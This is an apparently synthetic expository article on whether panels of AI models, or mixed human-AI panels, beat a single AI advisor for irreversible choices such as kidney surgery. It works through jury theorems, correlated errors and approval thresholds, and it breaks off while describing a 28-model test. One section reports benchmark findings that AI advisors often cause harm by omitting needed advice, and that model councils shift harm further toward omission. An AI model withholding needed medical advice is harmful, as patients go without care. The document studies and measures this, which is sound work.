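# Panels of AI models and people versus a single AI advisor for irreversible choices

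## What makes a choice irreversible and what a panel is meant to add

An irreversible choice is one whose bad outcome nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice. People now bring such choices to AI systems. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and that doctors routinely consult them for second opinions. Anyone who takes advice this way also has to decide how many advisors to ask and whether some should be human.

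The decision to remove a small mass from a kidney is irreversible, because surgeons cannot put the tissue back if the laboratory finds that the mass was harmless. Before the operation, only a biopsy, a tissue sample taken from the mass, can establish what it consists of, and surgeons often operate without one. *A National Study of the Rate of Benign Pathology After Partial Nephrectomy* (van den Brink, Debelle and colleagues, 2024) found benign tumors in 12% of 3,409 Dutch patients who had part of a kidney removed for suspected cancer. It cites rates of 31% for a national cohort in the United States and 19% for a meta-analysis of 47 studies. Sometimes surgeons remove the whole kidney. At the cancer center in *Avoidable Benign Kidney Tumor Resections*, they did so in 282 of 330 operations, and 16 of the 330 tumors were benign.

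The surgeon could consult a single advisor, which is one AI model whose recommendation the surgeon accepts or rejects, or a panel, which is several advisors whose judgments are combined by a stated rule. For example, a panel could have five models from different developers, with surgery going ahead if at least three recommend it. A mixed panel includes both people and AI models, such as a radiologist, a urologist and three models. Hospitals already run an all-human version, the multidisciplinary tumor board, and van den Brink and colleagues recommend that such boards discuss these patients and work out who would benefit from a biopsy before surgery.

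Any of these arrangements can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving an action that the advisor should have refused, here removing a harmless tumor. A false rejection is refusing an action that deserved approval, here leaving in place a cancer that goes on to spread. A panel that demands unanimity (a high approval threshold) will usually block more bad operations than a lone advisor, but it will also block more good ones.

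### Bias, variance and Galton's ox

People hope a panel will help mostly through pooling, which means combining advisors' independent judgments by averaging or voting, without discussion. The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787. The median guess was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found copying errors in both numbers and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the weight to 1,197 lb. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197 lb.

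Individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter of them were 1,162 lb or less and another quarter were 1,236 lb or more, so half the competitors missed by at least 35 lb.

Splitting each competitor's error into two parts shows why the average did so well. Bias, b, is the part everyone shares, and variance, σ², measures the scatter of individual guesses around their common center. The expected squared error is b² + σ² for one guess and b² + σ²/n for the average of n independent guesses, so the scatter shrinks as the crowd grows but the bias does not. In Plymouth the standard deviation σ was about 62 lb. With no bias, the average of 787 independent guesses should have landed within a few pounds of the truth (62/√787 is about 2.2), so matching it to the pound took a little luck. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes this canceling of unbiased errors as the first explanation that comes to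 mind for a crowd's accuracy.

If some feature of the ox had misled everybody into guessing 50 lb too high, the average would have been about 50 lb too high with 787 cards or 787,000, and the cards would have looked just as orderly. Galton thought it important that the judgments were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory and the like". A panel of AI models may have no such protection, because its members can share training data and methods. Error correlation (how much more often two advisors are wrong on the same cases than chance would predict) also makes the variance term shrink more slowly as advisors are added. Most of the benign tumors in the Dutch kidney series were oncocytomas. If all five models on a panel mistake oncocytomas for cancer, the surgeon gets five votes for an unnecessary operation, and probably more confidence than one vote would have given.

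The rule for pooling answers also matters. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that a few competitors writing zero or a million pounds would not have changed Galton's median but could have distorted the average. On a panel of five, a single extreme answer is a fifth of the evidence. Averaging also lets a member shift the result by exaggerating, which the median prevents.

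Relying heavily on the ox example would be a mistake. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) criticizes much of the evidence for crowd wisdom as anecdotes of this kind. It also points out that if the true value lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, which is already half the crowd. Beating a typical member is therefore a weak test. Beating the best member is much harder, and in Plymouth one competitor tied with the average by guessing 1,197 lb exactly. But nobody could have identified that competitor before the ox was weighed. Any comparison between a panel and its best single model has the same problem, because the best model may be known only afterwards.

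### What irreversibility changes

Every choice is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on the cost of restoring what was lost. Permanence alone does not justify great caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but does not call for special safeguards. On this view, irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse.

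An irreversible act also removes the chance to use what one learns later, which matters even to someone who cares only about averages. Economists worked this out in two separate papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

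Suppose, for example, that acting now gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 8 − 4 = 4, so someone who compares acting now with never acting will act. Now suppose that waiting reveals which outcome would follow but reduces the payoff by 1 in either case. The decision-maker then acts only in the good case and expects 8 − 1 = 7. Waiting is better by 3, even though acting now looked worthwhile. If waiting reduces the payoff by 5, its expected value is only 3, and acting now is better. The two options are equal when the reduction is 4, which is the expected loss that the information avoids (0.2 × 20).

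Waiting is better here because the mistake can't be undone. If a wrong decision could be corrected at a total cost of 2, acting now would be worth 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 and would be better than waiting at a cost of 1.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. Compare a decision-maker who will choose after learning the facts with one who must fix the later choice today on the basis of averages. The difference between them is the option value:

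E[max(act, refuse)] − max(E[act], E[refuse])

In the example this is 8 − 4 = 4. It can never be negative, because choosing the better action in each case does at least as well on average as committing to one action for all of them. Any loss from waiting must then be subtracted. The calculation doesn't assume risk aversion, and Henry likewise found that decision-makers who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often even when they are risk-neutral. The result holds for all-or-nothing choices like an operation. It is less clear-cut for investments of adjustable size, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, with some exceptions.

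Waiting has to teach something. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the value of delay depend on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, and if the ignorance will not lift, delay gains nothing. Small kidney tumors meet all of these conditions rather well. The 19% benign rate is close to the 0.2 of the example, a biopsy can supply information, and waiting is cheap. According to Kronstedt, Saffati and colleagues (2026), in *Current controversies with active surveillance management of small renal masses*, the cancer spread in fewer than 1% of patients at two American programs that rely heavily on regular scans and hold surgery in reserve. The surgery itself kills roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of patients. (These results come from a limited number of centers, and ten-year data are still lacking.)

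A panel is another way to get imperfect information before acting. Let a be the share of bad actions that an advisor approves and r the share of good actions that it refuses. With the payoffs above, and leaving out the cost of the advice, following the advisor is worth 8(1 − r) − 4a. A single advisor with a = 0.2 and r = 0.05 is worth 6.8. A stricter panel with a = 0.1 and r = 0.15 is worth 6.4, so it halves the false approvals but leaves the decision-maker slightly worse off. If the loss is 200 instead of 20, the panel is better, at 2.8 against −0.4 for the single advisor. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how large the loss from a bad action is, how common bad actions are, and how much is lost by refusing good ones.

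### Refusing and waiting can be irreversible too

Refusing to make an irreversible choice can also do a great deal of harm. Sunstein writes about climate policy that "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility", because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover and damage to the climate is hard to reverse.

Colorectal cancer is a medical example. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* pooled 20 studies and found a 12% higher risk of death with a four-week delay and 39% with a twelve-week delay. Cancer-specific survival also trended worse with delay, but the trend was not statistically significant. A larger review across cancers, summarized in German as *Effekt von Behandlungsverzögerungen auf die Mortalität von Krebserkrankungen*, covered 34 studies and about 1.27 million patients, and associated each four-week delay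 of curative surgery with 6% to 8% higher mortality. All 34 studies were retrospective, so patients who waited may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Even so, "wait and learn" looks like a much worse default here than for a two-centimeter kidney tumor.

AI advisors seem to err by omission quite often, at least in medicine. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 specialized clinical tools on cases modeled on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. The 80% figure is probably somewhat high, because the automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only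 implied it. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark built to measure harm from withheld medical advice, found the same tendency. All six models it tested scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by wrong advice, and GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 and 0.09 respectively.

When a model does not mention a test, the patient goes without it, just as they would after a false rejection, even though the model never advised against the test.

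Panels may shift the mix of harmful answers further toward omissions. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), councils of models gave harmful answers less often than individual models did, by 9 to 17.5 percentage points, but omissions accounted for 60.4% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 44.5% for the individual models. The councils still did better if the total number of harmful answers is what matters. But counting only the bad actions a panel blocks would overstate its benefit, because a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score.

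### Three questions for the evidence

A panel could raise average accuracy, lower variance (so that the advice depends less on which model happened to answer), or lower the rate of catastrophic error (mistakes that cause severe and lasting loss). It can do one of these without doing the others, though people often treat evidence of one as evidence of all three. For example, a panel that corrects nine trivial mistakes and introduces one fatal one has raised average accuracy but made catastrophic error more frequent. A panel whose members all share a bias can give stable advice that is wrong every time.

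Catastrophic error is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it is rare. Suppose a single advisor makes such an error once in 1,000 cases and a panel once in 2,000. If both are tested on 500 cases, there is a nearly even chance that neither makes a catastrophic error, and the test would then fail to show that the panel halves the risk.

Each kind of available evidence has limits. Voting theory can show what follows if advisors err in an assumed pattern, but not whether real advisors err that way. Running many models on the same questions directly measures their accuracy and how often they fail together, though mostly on questions where a wrong answer hurts nobody. Experiments with human and mixed human-AI groups can show how discussion and deference affect judgment, usually at modest stakes. Simulated crises test models on grave decisions, but the models may act differently outside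 a simulation. Hospitals, forecasters and nuclear forces have long used second opinions and double checks under real stakes. Most of that experience involves people checking people, and it seldom includes a comparison group that went without the check.

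## What voting theory promises when advisors share errors

The mathematical case for asking several advisors rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct, such as whether to operate on a kidney mass. It assumes that every advisor has the same probability of picking the correct option, that this probability is above one half, and that the advisors' errors are independent, so one advisor's error on a case doesn't make the others more or less likely to err. Under these conditions, a larger panel (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

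Take five independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

The error rate falls from 20% for one advisor to 5.8% for five. Three advisors would reach 89.6% and seven would reach 96.7%.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that a panel's accuracy keeps rising as members are added two at a time. Two new members can change the verdict only if the existing panel split by one vote. If each member is independently right 80% of the time, a panel of three is right by two votes to one in 38.4% of cases, and the new members overturn that verdict if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The panel is wrong by two votes to one in 9.6% of cases, and the new members correct it if both are right,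 which happens 64% of the time. The corrections add 6.1 percentage points and the new errors subtract 1.5, so accuracy rises from 89.6% to 94.2%.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each advisor is right less than half the time. If five independent advisors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

Real advisors also differ in skill. According to the literature review in Braha and de Aguiar (2026), *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, the majority of a very large independent panel is still almost certain to be right if its members are better than chance on average, but adding weaker members can make a small panel worse. For example, if one advisor is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, so anyone who knew which advisor was best would do better to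 follow that advisor alone.

A majority vote can raise average accuracy while approving more bad actions. Suppose 30% of proposed actions are bad, and an advisor judges 95% of the good ones correctly but only 45% of the bad ones. That advisor is right 80% of the time. If five such advisors vote, and their errors are independent within each group of actions, the majority is right 82.1% of the time. But it approves 59% of the bad actions, compared with 55% for a single advisor. To rule this out, each advisor has to be better than chance on the bad actions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) covers a version of the theorem with this stronger requirement, in which a judge must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

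Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes can correlate the votes of advisors who never communicate. Shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy or overheated room can push everyone toward the same mistake. Five AI models that answer in separate windows would not influence each other, but they could still make the same mistake.

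### Averaging estimates with correlated errors

When advisors give numbers and the decision-maker averages them, the damage from correlation is easy to calculate. Let each advisor's error have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two advisors' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With n advisors there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

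[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is 0, this is the familiar σ²/n. If r is 1, it is σ², and the extra advisors contribute nothing.

The effective number of advisors is the number of fully independent advisors that would reduce variance as much as the actual panel does. Independent advisors would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). It can never exceed 1/r, however many advisors join. With r = 0.5, five advisors are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no panel is worth more than two. (Correlations this large do occur, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from the estimated worth of a panel of nine AI judges.)

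Even a weak correlation between errors makes a large crowd's average much less accurate. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of Galton's 787 competitors would have been about as accurate as that of ten independent guessers, with a typical error of about 20 lb instead of 2.2 lb.

The effective number describes only variance. It doesn't account for a bias that all the advisors share, and it isn't a good predictor of how often a majority vote is wrong.

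### A model of correlated votes

A majority switches abruptly from right to wrong when half its members err, so votes need a different calculation. The usual tool is a one-factor model, which credit analysts call the Vasicek model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply it to panels of language models. It works as follows:

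1. Each case has a shared component W, which follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A high W means that the case tends to mislead everybody, like a harmless kidney tumor that looks exactly like cancer on the scan.
2. Each advisor also has a private component ε, which follows the same distribution and is independent of W and of the other advisors' private components.
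3. The advisor's hidden score is Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε. The weights keep the variance of Z at 1 and make ρ the correlation between any two advisors' scores. This ρ is the latent error correlation.
4. The advisor is right if Z is no higher than Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For p = 0.8 the cutoff is 0.84, because 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84.

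Fixing W means looking at one particular case. Only the private components then vary, so the advisors' errors on that case are independent. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, each advisor is right about 91% of the time on a typical case (W = 0) but only 13% of the time on a very misleading one (W = 2).

A large enough panel will therefore almost always be right on the typical case and almost always wrong on the misleading one. The dividing line is where each advisor is right exactly half the time, which happens when √ρ × W equals Φ⁻¹(p). An endless majority is wrong whenever W is above that line, so its error rate is

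Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(−0.842 / 0.775) = Φ(−1.087), or about 13.9%. A single advisor is wrong 20% of the time, so adding infinitely many more removes less than a third of the error. Five *independent* advisors would remove over two thirds. A latent correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Li and Hai measured averages of 0.58 to 0.60 between openly downloadable models from different families.

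The error rates for other correlations, with every advisor right 80% of the time, are roughly these:

| Latent error correlation ρ | Majority of five wrong | Endless majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When advisors' errors are highly correlated, the first few advisors provide most of the available benefit. With ρ = 0.6, going from one advisor to five reduces the error by about four percentage points, and going from five to infinity reduces it by only two more.

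This formula uses the correlation between the advisors' hidden scores, which is easy to confuse with the lower correlation between their yes-or-no votes. With p = 0.8, a correlation of 0.6 between the scores corresponds to only about 0.37 between the votes. Using 0.37 in the formula would give a floor of 8% instead of 14%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

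The model also shows why Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, are hard to satisfy together, a tension that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fundamental. Across all cases, the advisors are competent but their errors are not independent. Their errors are independent among cases with the same W, but for some values of W the advisors are worse than chance.

The correlation can also differ between good and bad actions, and Li and Hai calculate it separately for each. Suppose advisors are right 80% of the time on both, with a latent correlation of 0.2 on good actions and 0.8 on bad ones. A majority vote among an unlimited number of advisors would then refuse 3% of the good actions and approve 17% of the bad ones. If bad actions are rare, the panel's average accuracy would look excellent, but almost all of the improvement over a single advisor would be on good actions,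 where a mistake does less damage.

### When every advisor relies on the same source

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a more specific reason for shared errors. Jurors all see the same evidence rather than the crime itself, and sometimes that evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If ten jurors have wrongly voted "not guilty", the evidence is probably misleading, and the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too.

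In this model, voting corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but does not correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth. Dietrich and List also prove that if the standard of proof is strict enough, a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

For example, suppose the kidney scan points to the right answer in 90% of cases, and each of five models reads the scan correctly 87.5% of the time. A single model is then right 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125), and the majority of five is right 88.7% of the time. Five independent advisors of the same individual accuracy would be right 94.2% of the time under Condorcet's theorem. Adding more models cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

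When the scan is misleading, a panel of five models does worse than a single model. The single model misreads the scan, and so gets the right answer, 12.5% of the time, while a majority of the panel does so only 1.6% of the time. A biopsy would help more than a sixth model because it would supply new evidence.

The common source can also be an opinion leader whom advisors sometimes copy. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced early models of dependence between voters. Braha and de Aguiar credit the paper with showing that a single highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy, however large the group is. In the mechanism described in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), each advisor adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the advisors,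 the correlation between two advisors' votes is π². For a panel of AI models, the leader could be an outdated guideline that all of them have read.

With p = 0.8, the accuracy of a very large panel depends on whether π is above or below 0.375. When the leader is wrong, another advisor can be right only by judging independently and correctly, which has probability 0.8(1 − π). If π is below 0.375, this probability is more than one half, so the majority overrules the leader's mistakes and the panel's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If π is above 0.375, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes and accuracy approaches 80%, the same as a single advisor's.

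Braha and de Aguiar cite work by Pivato showing that even when votes are correlated, the probability that the majority is right can approach certainty as a group grows, if the average covariance between voters shrinks toward zero. This can happen, for instance, when each voter influences only a few neighbors. They also cite work by Ladha on negative correlation, which helps a panel because its members tend to make different mistakes. But there is no obvious reason to expect either condition to hold for a panel of five models that all learned from much the same text.

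### What pairwise correlations cannot show

Testing candidates in pairs and picking those whose errors correlate least is a sensible way to choose a panel, but it can't establish the co-failure rate, which is the share of cases on which every member is wrong at once.

Chen gives a small counterexample. Three advisors, A, B and C, are each wrong half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two of them are both wrong in exactly a quarter of cases. All of the following panels fit that description:

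| Who is wrong | Panel that never fails together | Independent panel | Panel that often fails together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

No test of single advisors or of pairs could tell these panels apart, yet all their members fail together at different rates, which are 0, 1/8 and 1/4. The panel whose members never all fail together has the worst majority vote. It is wrong three quarters of the time, because two members err whenever any member does, while the panel that fails together most often has the best majority vote and is wrong only a quarter of the time.

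The same problem arises with advisors who do better than coin-flippers. If three advisors are each right 80% of the time and every pair's errors are uncorrelated, the co-failure rate (how often all three are wrong together) can be anything from 0 to 4%. At 0, the majority is wrong in 12% of cases, always by two votes to one. At 4%, the majority is wrong in only 4% of cases, but every mistake is unanimous, so there is no dissent to warn of it.

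Positive correlation can have the same effect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example of a three-member panel in which each member is right 70% of the time and the votes have a correlation of about 0.52. The majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for an independent panel. But all three members are wrong in 20% of cases, about seven times the 2.7% rate for an independent panel.

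Pairwise correlation doesn't determine majority accuracy either. With p = 0.8, a correlation of 0.14 between votes, and an unlimited number of voters, the majority's error rate is about 5% in the one-factor model. In the opinion-leader model, it is 0 just below that correlation and 20% just above it. Braha and de Aguiar describe a result by Kaniovski that shows this in general and gives the highest and lowest majority accuracy possible for a given competence and correlation.

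For rare disasters, it matters most whether there are cases that every member gets wrong. Chen models this by supposing that all members fail together on a fixed share of cases and err independently on the rest. If that share is 5% and each of five members is wrong 20% of the time overall, all five are wrong in 5.0% of cases. A one-factor model with the same error rate and pairwise correlation predicts about 1.3%, and independence predicts 0.03%. The gap widens as the panel grows, because the one-factor prediction keeps falling toward zero while the rate in Chen's model never goes below 5%. Something like this seems to happen in practice. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, Chen found that all 67 models tested were wrong together on 5.2% of the problems, against a one-factor prediction of 2.1%.

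The co-failure rate also limits how accurate a panel can be. A rule that always picks some member's answer is wrong whenever all the members are wrong, so it cannot be right more often than 1 minus the co-failure rate. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and systems that send each question to the most suitable model.

The most such a rule can gain over the best single model is therefore the best model's error rate minus the co-failure rate. If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and everyone is wrong in 4%, a perfect rule gains six percentage points. Most rules gain less, because they sometimes choose a wrong answer when a member has the right one. With three independent advisors who are each right in 80% of cases, a perfect rule would be right in 99.2%, but a majority vote is right in only 89.6%.

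The ceiling doesn't apply to rules that can produce an answer no advisor gave. If two people guess that an ox weighs 1,150 lb and 1,250 lb, both may be wrong by about 50 lb while their average is nearly correct. But a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to operate, has only two possible answers, so a rule can't produce a third.

### Disagreement on a perfect panel

Good, independent advisors often disagree, and someone who consults them may wrongly take this as a sign that the panel has failed. Five independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time are unanimous in only a third of cases.

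Sasahara and colleagues call it visible dissent when at least two advisors stand on each side. If each of n independent advisors is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of visible dissent (for panels of at least four) is

1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p)

The subtracted terms are the chances that the panel is unanimous or has a single dissenter. For five advisors who are each right 80% of the time, the chance of at least two dissenters is 25.6%. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisors dissent in 61% of cases.

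As a panel grows, the probability of a correct majority and the probability of visible dissent both approach 100%. Sasahara and colleagues compared how fast they do so. If each of n advisors is correct with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of no visible dissent shrinks roughly like pⁿ, the probability that all of them are correct. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (√(4pq))ⁿ. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 0.8. Below 0.8, the probability of dissent approaches 100% faster, and a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens at 6 advisors when p = 0.6, at 14 when p = 0.7 and at 32 when p = 0.75. At 0.8 or above it never happens, although splits still become common.

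A panel can be both split and right, and usually is. The majority keeps improving with panel size at any accuracy above one half, so panels still work at accuracies between one half and 0.8.

The margin of a vote still helps show how likely the majority is to be right. With 14 independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. With five independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time, the majority in a 3–2 vote is also right exactly 80% of the time, because two pairs of opposing votes cancel and leave one advisor's opinion. Someone facing an irreversible choice after a 3–2 vote is therefore no better informed than if they had asked one advisor, and has good reason to look for more evidence.

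A unanimous panel should be much more reassuring than a single advisor, but only if the advisors' errors are independent. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisors, each 70% accurate. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong together in about one in 20 million cases. With a latent correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong in about one in 66, and the share of cases with visible dissent fell from 95% to 63%.

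An unusually low rate of dissent might therefore reveal correlated errors before anyone knows which answers were right. Sasahara and colleagues propose this as a diagnostic but have not tried it on real panels. Dissent can also be low because the questions are easy, and one consistently weak advisor can turn otherwise unanimous votes into lone dissents without producing a visible split.

### What theory leaves open

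None of these models can determine how large the correlations are, so they have to be measured by running the advisors on the same cases and comparing their errors. Li and Hai measured latent correlations between different model families. For an advisor with 80% accuracy, they calculate that the middle 90% of those correlations would leave 21% to 90% of the original error, even with an infinitely large panel. A co-failure rate has to come from counting joint failures directly. For irreversible choices, the relevant count is of joint failures on bad actions, which may be a small part of any test.

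## How many advisors should have to agree before an irreversible step

A surgeon who consults five models could operate if any one of them recommends it, if a majority do, or only if all of them do. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) shows how the choice of rule affects false acceptances and false rejections.

Two fallible evaluators can be arranged as a hierarchy or a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator turns down goes to the other, and either one's approval is enough. If each evaluator independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p), which is higher unless p is 0 or 1.

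If two evaluators each independently approve 80% of good actions and 25% of bad ones, requiring both approvals lets through 6% of the bad actions and refuses 36% of the good ones. Polyarchy, where either approval is enough, lets through 44% of the bad actions but refuses only 4% of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favoring polyarchy were more plausible, but they were considering whole economies, where a second firm can pick up a good idea that the first one missed.

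Committees lie between these extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee that accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve it. Raising k means that fewer bad projects are accepted but more good ones are rejected, so no single threshold suits every purpose.

A hierarchy reaches the same verdicts as a committee that must be unanimous, but more cheaply, because consultation stops at the first refusal. With five independent advisors who each approve 25% of bad actions, a bad action would take only 1.3 consultations on average. (The verdicts are the same only if the later advisors aren't swayed by knowing that the earlier ones approved.)

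### Weighing one error against the other

Choosing a threshold requires an exchange rate between the two errors. Li and Hai define the loss from a rule as

loss = share of good actions refused + κ × share of bad actions approved

Here κ is the odds that a proposed action is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from approving a bad action to the harm from refusing a good one. A perfect rule has a loss of 0, and refusing everything has a loss of 1.

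In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20, κ is (0.2/0.8) × (20/10) = 0.5. Raising the possible loss to 200 raises κ to 5. But κ can be modest even when a mistake would be terrible, if bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, and approving it loses 1,000 times as much as refusing a good one, κ is about 1.

Li and Hai illustrate their model with five advisors who each approve 80% of good actions and 25% of bad ones. The table shows the error rates for every threshold, first with independent errors and then with a latent error correlation of 0.6 in the one-factor model.

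| Approvals required | Bad approved, independent | Good refused, independent | Bad approved, correlation 0.6 | Good refused, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 0.03% | 52.5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 36.7% | 0.7% | 33.5% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.3% | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 67.2% | 5.4% | 45.0% |

With independent errors, the losses are as follows:

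| κ | Single advisor | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | **0.16** | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.09 | **0.42** | 0.68 |
| 100 | 25.20 | 10.41 | 1.83 | **0.77** |

The best threshold is three approvals when κ is 1, four when κ is 10 and five when κ is 100. When κ is 10, following a single advisor or a simple majority is worse than refusing everything, but requiring four approvals is much better.

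A rough estimate of κ is usually enough. Raising the threshold from four to five changes the verdict only when exactly four advisors approve, which happens for 41% of good actions and about 1.5% of bad ones. The stricter rule is better if κ is above the ratio of these two numbers, which is 28. The same ratio for exactly three approvals is 2.3, so a threshold of four is best for any κ between 2.3 and 28. If κ is above 336, even five approvals aren't enough, and the decision-maker should refuse without consulting the panel.

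Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is the best rule when κ is 1 and advisors are equally likely to make either error. They also find that the number of approvals required should rise with the size of the panel, but by less than the number of members added.

If independent advisors are right 80% of the time on both good and bad actions, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by four and each refusal divides them by four, so only the number of approvals minus refusals matters. If κ is 100, this lead must be at least four. On a panel with an odd number of members, the smallest such lead is five, so votes of 5–0, 10–5 and 15–10 would all be just enough. Requiring unanimity from 25 such advisors would be far too strict, since they would all approve a good action less than 0.4% of the time.

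### Strict thresholds need independent errors most

The calculation for a 15–10 vote treats every vote as independent evidence, which is wrong if the advisors' errors are correlated. Li and Hai prove that under unanimity, any positive correlation between advisors' errors on bad actions raises the false-acceptance rate. In the five-advisor example, a latent correlation of 0.6 raises the unanimous panel's rate from 0.1% to 5.4%, while the majority's rate only doubles. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the panel approves 25% of the bad actions and refuses 20% of the good ones whatever the threshold, the same as a single advisor.

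Correlation also changes which threshold is best. With a correlation of 0.6, requiring three approvals is best only up to a κ of about 1.2, four up to 2.7 and five up to about 10. Above that, refusing everything is better than any threshold rule. If κ were 100, someone who assumed the advisors were independent would require unanimity and expect a loss of 0.77, but the actual loss would be about 5.9.

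If all advisors must agree, the false-acceptance rate is the co-failure rate on bad actions, or how often every advisor wrongly approves one. Measuring it requires testing the panel on many bad actions. If a panel unanimously approves none of 300 bad test cases, its co-failure rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), which would still be too high for some decisions.

### A test with 28 models

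Li and Hai tried this approach on 28 language models, 20 of them openly downloadable and 8 available through online services, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had to approve or reject 1,557 items:

- 400 factual claims, each with a sentence of evidence
- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug
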